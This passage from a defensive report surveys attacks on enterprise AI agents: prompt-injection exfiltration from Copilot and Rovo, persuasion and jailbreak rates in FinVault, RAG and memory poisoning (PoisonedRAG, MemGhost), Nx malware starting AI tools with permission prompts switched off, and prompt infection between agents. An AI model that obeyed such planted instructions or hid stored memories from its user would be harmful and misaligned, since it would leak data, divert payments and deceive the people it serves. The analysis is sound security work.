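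Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and reports that the company had fully mitigated it, with no known exploitation. The flaw scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, partly because the victim had to click. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Varonis later found another Copilot flaw that leaked data through a crafted link, and that Microsoft patched this flaw in August 2026.

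PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a different weakness in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo. The victim uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to a URL on the attacker's server, and opens that URL. When the victim returns to the chat, they see the suggested ticket updates and no sign of the theft.

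PromptArmor repeated the attack with Rovo's web search switched off for the whole organisation, and it still worked. The setting disabled searching, but Rovo could still use a separate tool for opening search results. An administrator who saw that the setting was off could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer had access to the web. PromptArmor says the attack worked because nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the web address itself.

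PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up twice, heard nothing further, and published on 5 August while the flaw was still open. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August and had no independent confirmation that the attack worked with web search off.

Atlassian fixed a second Rovo flaw, RovoBlast, in which a link loaded the attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker, who reported the flaw, demonstrated the theft of an API key from a Confluence page. The instructions asked Rovo to identify a bird in a picture, but Rovo first had to add the confidential data to the picture's address. Atlassian received the report in November 2025, paid a $6,000 reward and deployed the fix on 8 July 2026. Neither Atlassian nor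 the researchers have said whether that fix affected the flaw PromptArmor found.

Asked by the press about RovoBlast, Atlassian said it was working with customers on protective controls and investing in further solutions, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. The company compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to verify that content comes from a trusted source. This advice may help an employee about to upload a file from the web, but it is much less useful to a support team, whose job is to read tickets from strangers.

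### Closing the channels, and what it costs users

A company can block some of these routes with fixed rules in ordinary software, which work even if nobody recognises the attack. Microsoft (2025) lists such rules against "known data exfiltration methods" among its defences. However, as SearchLeak shows, a rule that blocks one known method may leave a close variant open.

Lists of allowed destinations prevent the app or agent from contacting any other site. Users lose pictures and links from sites that nobody has approved, and administrators have to keep adding the sites that employees need. Administrators can reduce that work by approving a whole domain, but one domain can host hundreds of services. Varonis recommends checking every approved domain for services that fetch addresses supplied by users.

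A deceived agent may be able to send files to an attacker through an approved service if that service accepts uploads and the attacker can open an account there. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, restricts outgoing web traffic to an approved list by default, but Willison reports that PromptArmor found a way to steal files through Anthropic's own API domain, which was on the list.

Apps can also show a button instead of loading outside images automatically, so data can't leave through image requests unless the user presses it. This is a modest inconvenience in a bank or mail assistant, which can still show its own charts and icons, but a greater one in a shopping assistant, whose users expect to see products from many sellers. Blocking images doesn't stop data from leaving through links, web tools or outgoing messages.

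A stricter rule lets the agent open only addresses that appear, character for character, in the user's request or in search results, not addresses the model has written. This would have stopped PromptArmor's attack on Rovo, because the stolen data was part of the address. The rule also blocks many useful actions, such as opening a travel site's results page for a particular date, because the agent has to put the date into the address.

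An agent that follows that rule can still leak a little data. Suppose an attacker's page contains ten links, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the agent may open any of them. The agent can reveal a six-digit login code by opening six links in the right order, without writing an address. Sending the 30 customer records from the earlier calculation this way would take thousands of requests, so the rule makes bulk theft much harder but does not fully protect short secrets. Limiting how many links the agent may open from one site would help, but would make the agent worse at research.

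Reddy and Gujral propose asking the user for approval before Copilot contacts an outside site. People may approve such requests out of habit, especially if an agent opens dozens of pages an hour. Each request also has to include the data's final destination. In EchoLeak, the first destination was Microsoft Teams, so a user shown only that would have been deciding whether to trust Teams.

None of these rules stops data from leaving in the reply to a support ticket, because the ticket's author is a legitimate recipient. An employee can read each reply before it goes out, but this reduces the time the assistant saves. Alternatively, a company can give the assistant access only to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, but it then cannot search other customers' cases for a solution, which is one of its more useful functions. More elaborate systems label confidential data and track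 where it goes, so that software can block it from outgoing messages.

### Demonstrations and real thefts

The evidence for these four flaws comes from researchers' demonstrations. None of the researchers or vendors has reported a theft from a real organisation.

| Flaw | What the victim did | How the data left | Fixed | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Picture fetched through Teams | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
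| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Picture fetched through Bing | By June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| RovoBlast | Clicked a link | Web address opened by Rovo | July 2026 | None reported |
| Rovo file attack | Uploaded a file and asked for help | Web address opened by Rovo | Not confirmed as of 8 August 2026 | None reported |

Aim, Varonis and PromptArmor sell products that protect against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft and Atlassian acknowledged and fixed three of the four flaws. It is unclear how easily a criminal could have used the flaws, because the researchers showed that each attack could work but did not publish success rates. Aim's team spent about three months studying Copilot before it had a working attack.

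The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none took place. In both Copilot attacks, the victim's browser contacted only Microsoft's domains, and Microsoft's servers made the final request to the attacker. A company monitoring its own network would have seen no unusual destination. Microsoft is better placed to search for such requests, so its statements carry some weight, but it did not explain in them how it had checked.

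## Attackers who log in: dishonest users and intruders

A bank customer can ask the bank's AI assistant for someone else's statement, and so can an intruder with a stolen password or token. Whether they succeed depends mostly on how the system determines whose records a request may access.

### Whether the model or the server checks permission

Suppose a customer called Ana logs in and asks the assistant for the September statement of another customer, Ben.

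In one design, the model decides whose records to show, and the bank instructs it to show customers only their own. Its statement tool takes an account number and a month, and logs in to the database with a service account that can read every customer's statements. The model may well refuse Ana's first request for Ben's statement. But if she then writes that she is Ben's carer, or a bank employee testing the system, the model may call the tool with Ben's account number. The database then returns Ben's statement because the service account has permission to read it. Ana can try as often as the bank lets her, and each refusal helps her word the next attempt.

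In the other design, the server stores Ana's identity in her session when she logs in. It adds that identity to every call the assistant makes, and the database returns only her records. Even if Ana persuades the model to request Ben's statement, the database returns nothing, because the model cannot change who is logged in.

The identity has to come from the session. If the model fills in the customer's number when it calls the statement tool, the bank is back to the first design. The bank also has to apply the check to copies of its data, because a search index or a shared memory that contains Ben's transactions could reveal them to Ana without any call to the main database.

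The server's check takes more work to build. The bank has to specify which records each person may see, including joint account holders, people with power of attorney, and accountants with several clients. The check is even harder to build for staff assistants, because a call-centre employee may legitimately open any customer's record. One option is to let the assistant open a record only while that customer has an active call or case.

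Checking Ana's identity also doesn't limit what she can do to her own records. A travel company might let her change the date of her booking, but it would not want her to set the price.

### A travel agent that gave away a trip

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes both problems in one travel-booking agent. Tenable, a security company, built the agent itself in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees make agents without writing code. It stored invented customer data, including card numbers, in a SharePoint file. It then gave the agent functions for creating, reading and updating bookings, along with restrictive instructions.

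Tenable had chosen a function that fetches a single record, expecting it to limit each customer to one reservation at a time. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the function three times and returned the card details for all three. The request needed no injection, because nothing checked that the person asking had made the bookings. Web developers have long known this mistake from ordinary websites, where a visitor changes the number in a web address and sees another customer's order.

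The agent had permission to update bookings so that customers could change their travel dates or number of guests. That permission also covered the price, and the researchers used an injection to make the agent reduce it from $1,000 to $0.

A check on the logged-in customer would have protected the card details but not the price, because customers are allowed to edit their own bookings. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to specific fields, even if the company has to split up its data to do so. The travel company could also calculate the price in ordinary code from its own catalogue and ignore any price the agent supplies.

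Tenable sells security for AI systems and chose the agent's permissions itself, so the test doesn't show how many real companies make these mistakes. But they are easy to make, especially for employees with no security training. Tenable reports no patch from Microsoft, and the fix is mainly up to whoever builds the agent.

### Talking a financial agent into breaking the rules

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a user can persuade a financial agent to do something it should refuse. They built 31 simulated workplaces for tasks such as loan approval and insurance claims, each with a database that the agent could change. They judged most attacks by the agent's actions and their effect on the database, so an attack would not normally count as successful if the agent sounded compliant but did nothing wrong.

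The workplaces contain 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations. In a simulated review of international transfers, for example, one tool checks the recipient against sanctions lists, and another sends the money. The payment tool has a setting that overrides the sanctions check, and the model can switch it on. A third tool splits transfers into smaller ones, so an attacker can try to get $50,000 sent as ten payments of $5,000, which avoids automatic reporting to regulators.

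Yang and colleagues tried eight techniques on each weakness, making 856 attacks in all, against ten models. They sorted the techniques into three groups. The averages below come from their results for each technique.

| Group | What the attacker does | Attacks per model | Average success across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Includes fake tool data or fake system instructions in the request | 214 | 27.3% |
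| Jailbreaking | Assigns the model a role, escalates gradually, encodes the request, or presents it as hypothetical | 428 | 27.1% |
| Finance-specific persuasion | Poses as someone with authority, or appeals to urgency or sympathy | 214 | 26.3% |

On average, the three groups of techniques did about equally well, which doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that finance-specific persuasion is a much greater threat than technical attacks. Individual techniques differed more, from 21% for encoded requests to 33% for role play. Yang and colleagues use role play as their main example of persuasion, but they class it as jailbreaking.

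The choice of model mattered far more than the group of attacks. The average success rate was 50.0% against Qwen3-Max and 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. But a dishonest customer can try several techniques, and only one has to work. At least one of the eight succeeded on 86% of the weaknesses with Qwen3-Max, 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fewer attacks succeeded against Haiku than against Sonnet (57 versus 63), so a bank comparing average success rates would choose Haiku, even though attacks succeeded on more weaknesses with it (28 versus 22).

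Yang and colleagues suggest that the Claude models did well partly because they tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. However, each test ended after ten turns, and a real attacker could keep answering the models' questions.

In two of the cases, ordinary software could enforce the rules without a model's judgement. In one, an attacker posing as a colleague asked the agent to approve a loan of 1.5 million yuan for a customer who earned 15,000 yuan a month. The agent refused because the bank's limit was 15 times monthly income, or 225,000 yuan. Software could reject any loan above that limit. In the other, an attacker described a split transfer as a system test, and the agent carried it out. Software could add up related transfers before deciding whether to report them. It is harder to write a rule for an insurance claim that depends on whether an emergency justifies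 an exception.

Yang and colleagues report the highest success rates in insurance for several models, and they attribute the lower rates in lending to its clearer rules. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is unreliable because their list of scenarios puts an insurance-claims review under lending and an online-lending system under insurance.

They also tested three models that flag attacks.

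| Detector | Attacks flagged | Honest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged honest requests more often than attacks. Both LLaMA Guard models sort text into general categories of harm, such as non-violent crime, and a request to approve a loan looks much the same whether or not the customer qualifies. Even LLaMA Guard 4, the best of the three, would be hard to use. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, it would catch about six of the ten attacks in 10,000 requests and also flag nearly 3,000 honest ones.

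FinVault is evidence that persuasion works, but weaker evidence of how often it would work in a real bank. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist more of the attacks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate counts a minor breach the same as a large theft. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of real financial operations.

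### When the server has the wrong person

A server that checks identity on every call must still identify the caller correctly. ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services. The software includes a chatbot that employees can use from outside programs such as Slack. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could use the chatbot as that employee. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-12420.

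According to AppOmni, two mistakes caused it. ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret key for connecting outside programs to its AI agents, so anyone who learned the key could use it against any company with those connections active. ServiceNow also linked anyone using the key to an employee's account by email address alone, without asking for a password or a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The system then treated the attacker's messages as the employee's.

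AppOmni considers the impersonation fairly harmless by itself. The older chatbot followed fixed scripts, such as filing a ticket, and its replies went to an address the attacker did not control. The AI agents let the attacker do much more. ServiceNow had given customers an example agent that could create records in any database table. Impersonating an administrator, Costello used it to create a new account with full administrator rights.

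The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the conversation that the attacker was conducting under the administrator's name, so the attacker could approve the changes. The attacker did not have to deceive the model. The database check that stops Ana from seeing Ben's statement would not have helped, because the database would have treated the attacker as an administrator.

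AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the key and removing the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to customers who run their own. It also reports that there was no evidence of criminal use. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January.

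AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. Most of the fault lay in ordinary login code, but the agent made it possible to take over the system rather than just send misleading messages. AppOmni advises companies to require a second factor whenever they link an outside identity to an account, and to switch off unused agents, because Costello could run an active agent even if the company had never made it available in a chat channel.

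### Salesloft Drift: a chat product's keys

In August 2025, an intruder stole data from hundreds of companies through an AI chat product without deceiving its model. The product, Drift, is made by the sales-software company Salesloft and chats with visitors to a company's website. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. A connected app holds an OAuth token, a string that gives it access to the account without the user's password or second factor. Anyone who steals the token can usually do whatever the app could do.

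Salesloft traced the theft to its account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The intruder had access to that account from March to June 2025, SecurityWeek reports, and later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into those systems or why the tokens were there.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google researchers, describes how the intruder then used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August. The intruder counted the records in each company's Salesforce account, then exported details of users, customer accounts and support cases. One query could return up to 10,000 cases. The intruder seems mainly to have wanted more credentials, and searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could open other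 systems.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google then found that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The attackers used Drift's AI only for its access token. The theft would have worked just as well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same access to Salesforce. The case still matters to companies that use AI components, because connecting an assistant to mail, files and customer records creates more of these tokens, and an outside supplier often holds them.

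### Nx: malware that asked for help

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of software-building tools installed about 6 million times a week. They had stolen the token that Nx's maintainers used to publish new versions. The malicious packages were available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack.

When a developer installed one, it collected passwords and tokens from the machine and posted them publicly on GitHub under the victim's account. It also looked for three AI tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search for files likely to contain secrets. It started the tools with settings meant to switch off their requests for permission. An AI coding tool can often read whatever its user can read, so the malware used that access much as an outsider uses a mail assistant's access.

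*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. Another company, GitGuardian, counted 2,349 distinct secrets, according to The Hacker News (2025). Attackers then used the leaked GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public.

The AI tools added little to this total, and the malware's ordinary code, which read tokens from known places, did most of the damage. About half of the victims had an AI tool installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because its default settings kept it inside the project folder. In many other cases the tools searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. Wiz found that the AI search took data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 distinct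 working secrets.

The attackers rewrote their request twice during the attack. One version described the search as authorised security testing, which led to more refusals. *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) also found that the requests were not very effective. A plain-language request can find files that the malware's author did not think of, and its varying wording may help it avoid detection, but it works only if the victim has a working AI tool that complies with the request. Models have improved much since August 2025, so a similar search today might find more files or be refused more often.

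Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who went from a developer's stolen GitHub token to full control of a company's cloud systems in under 72 hours, then read stored files and shut down production servers. According to the report's summary, language models automated part of this progress. However, its detailed timeline mentions an AI tool only at the start, when the malware tried to search the developer's machine. The later speed came from a conventional hacking program and an automated account with permission to create administrators.

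### Tokens, identities and logs

A token that expires quickly gives a thief less time to use it. Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the pages that exposed them. About 5% remained valid after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. If the tokens had expired after an hour, most would have been useless before anyone found them.

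Nx's maintainers have replaced their long-lived publishing token with a system in which the package registry recognises Nx's own release process, and a person must approve each release with a second factor. The approval matters because the intruder in Google Cloud's case also faced temporary tokens, but controlled an account that could request new ones. In the Drift theft, the intruder had stolen refresh tokens, which an app uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Drift's customers would have needed a further limit, such as accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers. That would have blocked the anonymous network addresses that Larsen and colleagues list among the attack's sources.

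If an assistant uses the identity of the employee who asked, instead of a shared connection, a stolen token gives access only to the records that employee can see, and the log shows who made each query. This works less well for tasks that run overnight with no user present, which need their own account with narrow permissions. It also would not have stopped the Nx malware, which was already running as the developer. An AI coding tool with its own restricted account, or one confined to the project folder, would have had access to fewer secrets.

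Logs help when each of an attacker's requests is permitted on its own. A useful log records who was logged in, which tool the component called, what it asked for and how many records came back. In Tenable's test, such a log would have shown one customer reading three people's bookings in a row. The Drift intruder deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still work out what data the intruder had taken. Google Cloud recommends setting alerts for unusually large exports and monitoring AI tools' logs for signs that someone is using the tools to list sensitive files.

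An alert has to arrive quickly to prevent a loss. The victim in the Nx attack that Google Cloud described noticed the intruder after three days, by which time the intruder had administrator rights. Detailed logs also create a risk, because they may contain customer data that the assistant retrieved. A company that keeps them has to protect them as carefully as the database and make sure the assistant can't read or delete them.

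## How records, stored knowledge and answers are altered

An attacker can alter data inside a system even if the routes by which data leaves it are blocked. Security specialists call this an attack on integrity, meaning the correctness of data. The attacker can change a business record directly, or change something the AI component relies on for its answers, such as the documents it searches, its memory or the operator's standing instructions.

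### Business records

An AI component with a write tool may be able to change a delivery address, a credit limit or a supplier's bank details, and the altered record looks like any other. In Tenable's test, a user typed the request that cut the price of a trip to $0, but an outsider could hide a similar instruction in a document the component reads.

The evidence for this comes mainly from simulations. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built CrAIBench, a test for agents that handle cryptocurrency. Some of its tasks involve records as well as payments. In one, the user asks the agent to change a vote in an online organisation to "abstain", and the attacker supplies text telling it to vote for a proposal first, claiming that someone has already approved this. In another, the user asks for a trade, and the attacker supplies text that names a different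 token to buy and cites a security policy as the reason.

In the trading example, the user asked for a trade, and the attacker changed only one detail. Software that checks only whether the user requested a trade would let it through. To detect the change, the software would have to compare the token, the amount and every other detail with the request, which is difficult if the user left some of them for the agent to decide.

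### The documents behind the answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI component searches a store of documents and answers from what it retrieves. An attacker who can add to that store, for example by editing a wiki page or uploading a file, can change the answers without access to the model.

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the search must retrieve the planted text, and the text must then make the model give the answer the attacker wants.

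The search returns the k texts most similar to the question, so the planted text must score among the top k to be retrieved. It must also lead the model to give the false answer, so Zou and colleagues wrote text that would do this even if it were the only text in the context. The two conditions can conflict, because a text identical to the question would score very highly but contain no answer. The researchers therefore joined two pieces of text, one to resemble the question and one to supply the false answer.

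The attacker did not need to see the document store or query the model. When the attacker planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 legitimate ones, the models gave the false answer to 97% of those questions in one dataset. The store's size offered little protection because the model saw only five texts per question, and all five could be the attacker's.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested a harder and more realistic case, with one planted text per question and GPT-5-mini as the model. The planted text stated that many older sources were out of date, which gave the model a reason to discount the genuine passages. Korn also tested an ordinary false passage without this claim. The success rates below cover only cases in which the design answered the question correctly without an attack and the planted text reached the model.

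| Design | How it uses the documents | Ordinary false passage | Passage that discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Answers from ten passages in one step | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Searching agent | Chooses its own searches and can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | Ten copies of the model read one passage each, then argue | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model | Writes code to examine about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

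An ordinary false passage resembles an honest mistake, such as an old policy that nobody deleted. Plain retrieval repeated it about half the time, while the searching agent and the recursive model did much better. Korn could not tell whether the recursive model reasoned better or had far more genuine text to outweigh the false passage. The debate design was hard to use even without an attack, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions.

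Wikipedia contains the answers to Korn's questions, and the model may have been able to produce some of them from its training alone. Its training would not have covered a company's internal refund policy, so an attack on private documents might succeed more often.

Zou and Korn both assumed that the attacker knows the question in advance. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes planted rules that rank highly for every type of question an operator might ask. But it counts an attack as successful once a planted rule is retrieved into the model's context, so its results don't establish how often the rule changes an answer.

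Assistants that research a topic on the web have a similar weakness. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that their many searches often lead back to a small set of pages that the public can edit. In a simulation with 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, altering one page made the resulting reports recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. The researchers could not fully test OpenAI's and Google's products without putting false content on the live web, but found that 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research were to user-written content.

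Some detectors look for unusual patterns in the search scores of the retrieved texts. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that one such detector stopped 59 of 60 false answers when the context contained one planted text, but none when it contained five. With five, the planted texts made up most of the context, so they had little genuine text to stand out from. They also told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, but on one set of questions this raised the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 35% to 61%. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the size of this effect may not carry over to current models.

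A small change to a genuine document may be harder to detect than a planted instruction. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a test in which a checking agent reliably blocked injected instructions but struggled with edits that swapped one name or value for another. For example, if an attacker changes a refund period from 30 days to 60, the policy still reads normally and contains no instruction to detect.

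### The component's memory

Mao and colleagues describe three ways to attack the memory of a financial agent:

- Poisoning what the agent writes. The attacker puts false content into something the agent records, such as a message, a tool's output or the details of a transaction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a review of attacks on a popular open-source agent, notes that ordinary users can do this just by asking questions.
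- Manipulating what the agent retrieves. The attacker words an entry so that the memory search prefers it for certain topics, much as PoisonedRAG does with documents.
- Exploiting outdated entries. The attacker doesn't need to plant anything if the agent still remembers an old spending limit or price and acts on it.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated memory poisoning on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They began with an ordinary prompt injection. They connected an agent to an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, then posted a reply asking it to send money to another address. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real cryptocurrency. Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it stopped this attack.

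That defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and apps and included it in the model's context. The earlier payment resembled the new request, so the model treated the request as normal.

The researchers then used Discord, a chat service, to send the agent a message containing a fake record of earlier conversation, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message in the shared history. When another user later asked it on X to make a transfer, it sent the money to the attacker's address. This transfer took place on a test network, as did another for which the researchers edited an agent's memory database themselves.

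In CrAIBench, injections in retrieved data almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the test. False memories still worked 55.1% of the time on the most capable model. The test placed those memories directly into the context, so the figure applies only if the attacker has already stored them.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process, from a single email to the assistant's behavior in a later session. Their attack, MemGhost, uses a model trained to write emails that make a personal assistant store a false memory without telling the user. They trained the model on a simulated assistant, rewarding emails that got the memory stored and kept it out of the visible reply. Then they sent each new email once to a real assistant and asked a related question in a later session. They counted an attack as successful only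 if the assistant stored the memory, did not reveal it and later acted on it.

With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases when the assistant checked the inbox on a schedule, and in 75.0% when the user asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model. The rates apply only to false memories already known to be effective. Zhang and colleagues had first inserted 200 candidates directly and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour.

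A detector that inspected each email missed 92% of the attacks. A second detector, which reviewed everything the assistant did, missed 93% of the attacks on one assistant and 40% on another. Asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done was far more effective at exposing the attacks.

| Model | Memory stored, ordinary request | Attack succeeded, ordinary request | Memory stored, report requested | Attack succeeded, report requested |
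|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 48.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 94.6% | 19.6% |

Asking for a report mostly ended the concealment, but the false memory often remained, and the user still had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Nobody reads a reply when the assistant checks the inbox on a schedule and has nothing to announce.

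### The operator's standing instructions

An attacker who changes the operator's standing instructions can affect every user's answers at once. In March 2026, a security company said it had found this weakness in Lilli, an assistant McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees.

*How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that CodeWall's AI agent got into the database of Lilli, McKinsey's platform, within two hours and without a password. The agent found 22 connection points that required no login, one of which recorded users' searches in the database. The programmers had used parameterised values, the standard protection against SQL injection, but had pasted the names of the data fields directly into the SQL command. The agent put its own SQL in those names.

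CodeWall says this gave it write access, and that the same database held Lilli's standing instructions, in 95 configurations. An intruder could have rewritten them with one command, for example to skew financial advice or remove safety rules. CodeWall does not say it changed any of them. It says such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but this is true only if the company doesn't log changes to its database.

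CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March and says McKinsey closed all the open connection points the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed the problem within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the instructions.

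CodeWall sells security testing. It did not publish its exact commands, so outsiders cannot retrace each step, as Promptfoo, another security vendor, points out. McKinsey confirmed in a statement that there was a flaw, but not that the instructions were writable. The way in was an ordinary programming mistake, as a security director told the technology news site The Stack. The AI component made the possible consequences worse, because employees would have had little reason to doubt an answer from their firm's own tool.

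### Spread between agents

Mao and colleagues describe the "Prompt Infection" experiments on multi-agent systems, in which an injected instruction told one agent to copy the instruction into its outgoing messages. The next agent followed the instruction and passed it on, so a single hostile text could spread through a network. The infection can also carry another command, such as one to change a record, to an agent with the right tool, even if the agent that first read the hostile text lacks that tool.

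Whether an infection grows depends on how many agents each infected agent contacts and how often the instruction works. Suppose each infected agent messages five new agents, and the instruction works on 30% of them. Each infection then causes 1.5 more on average, so new infections increase each round. If a filter halves the success rate, each infection causes only 0.75 more on average, and the spread tends to die out. A filter that misses half the messages can still prevent an epidemic, although it won't protect the first agents. Real agents that share a model may also all fall for the same instruction.

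Mao and colleagues recommend labelling each message with its origin and cleaning text from other agents more strictly. Agents that share a memory, as in ElizaOS, need the same protection for stored text, because a false entry can reach them without being sent in a message. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on risks between agents as still largely exploratory.

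### Why alteration is harder to notice

Data theft usually involves an unusual transfer, such as a request to an unknown server or a very large export, but an alteration may be a single permitted change by an authorised component. The company can then detect the change only if it knows what the record contained before or what it should contain.

The harm may also come long after the attack. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and uses it in an unrelated task weeks later. By then, the user has no reason to connect the bad answer with the page. Some alterations are noticed quickly, such as when a customer complains about a wrong delivery address, but slightly worse advice might never prompt a complaint.

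### Tracing, preventing and undoing changes

Mao and colleagues propose attaching an origin record to everything an agent stores. The record would contain the source, the time and a hash of the original context (a short code that changes if the text changes). A company that discovers a hostile email could then find every note that came from it. Ordinary software has to attach the record, because a deceived model might record the wrong source. If the agent combines several notes into a summary, the summary needs the origin records of all of them. An origin record cannot establish that a statement is true, so a false message from a supplier's hacked mailbox would still have a genuine record.

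Restricting what an agent may write prevents some changes altogether. A support assistant might be able to add notes to a customer's file but not edit the credit limit, and the memory software might reject anything from an unknown sender. But a mail assistant that rejected unknown senders' information couldn't remember that a new client had moved a meeting. *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes letting the agent keep an outside claim but not treat it as authority for an action. That would stop a stored note from adding a recipient to future emails, but wouldn't necessarily keep a false date or price from affecting an answer. *ZoneClaw* also reports a case in which this restriction worked as designed but the agent failed at its legitimate task.

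CodeWall says companies rarely keep a version history of their standing instructions. Companies could manage these instructions like program code by saving each version, requiring a second person to approve changes, and giving the running system read-only access. The system could also compare the hash of its current instructions with the hash of the approved version before each session. This check would have exposed a rewrite of Lilli's instructions if the approved hash was stored outside the database the intruder controlled. It would not help against an intruder who could approve new versions, or against hostile text in documents and memory.

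Rollback restores an earlier version of the data after an attack. Suppose an agent stores a false memory on 3 March and the company notices on 1 June. Restoring the 2 March backup of the agent's memory would remove the false entry, along with three months of legitimate notes. Deleting only the false entry would keep those notes, but also any conclusions the agent had drawn from it. Records of where each entry came from make these conclusions easier to find and remove. To choose a backup, the company has to know when the attack began, since later backups will contain the false entry too. Rollback cannot reverse a decision someone has already made based on a false answer.

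Checking entries against an independent record can catch false ones whose origin looks genuine. Mao and colleagues suggest regularly comparing an agent's stored experiences with the public record of transactions on a blockchain. A company could similarly compare a contract term in its database with the signed contract, or a price with the catalogue. The component must not be able to edit the record used for the check, and the two records must not come from the same altered document. Some information has no second record. For example, if an agent's memory contains a customer's supposed preference for high-risk investments, the company may have to ask the customer.

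## How payments are diverted or forged

An attacker can interfere with a payment at four points: the information the payer relies on, the choice of what to buy, the payee and amount, and the authority to order the transfer. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy ten laptops. An attacker might plant false bank details for the usual supplier, steer the agent towards a dishonest shop, get it to alter the account number in the payment request, or make the payment system accept an order that nobody at the company gave.

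A check at one stage of the payment process often misses an attack at another. Software that compares each payment with its invoice would detect a changed account number, but it would approve a payment for overpriced laptops or one based on a forged invoice.
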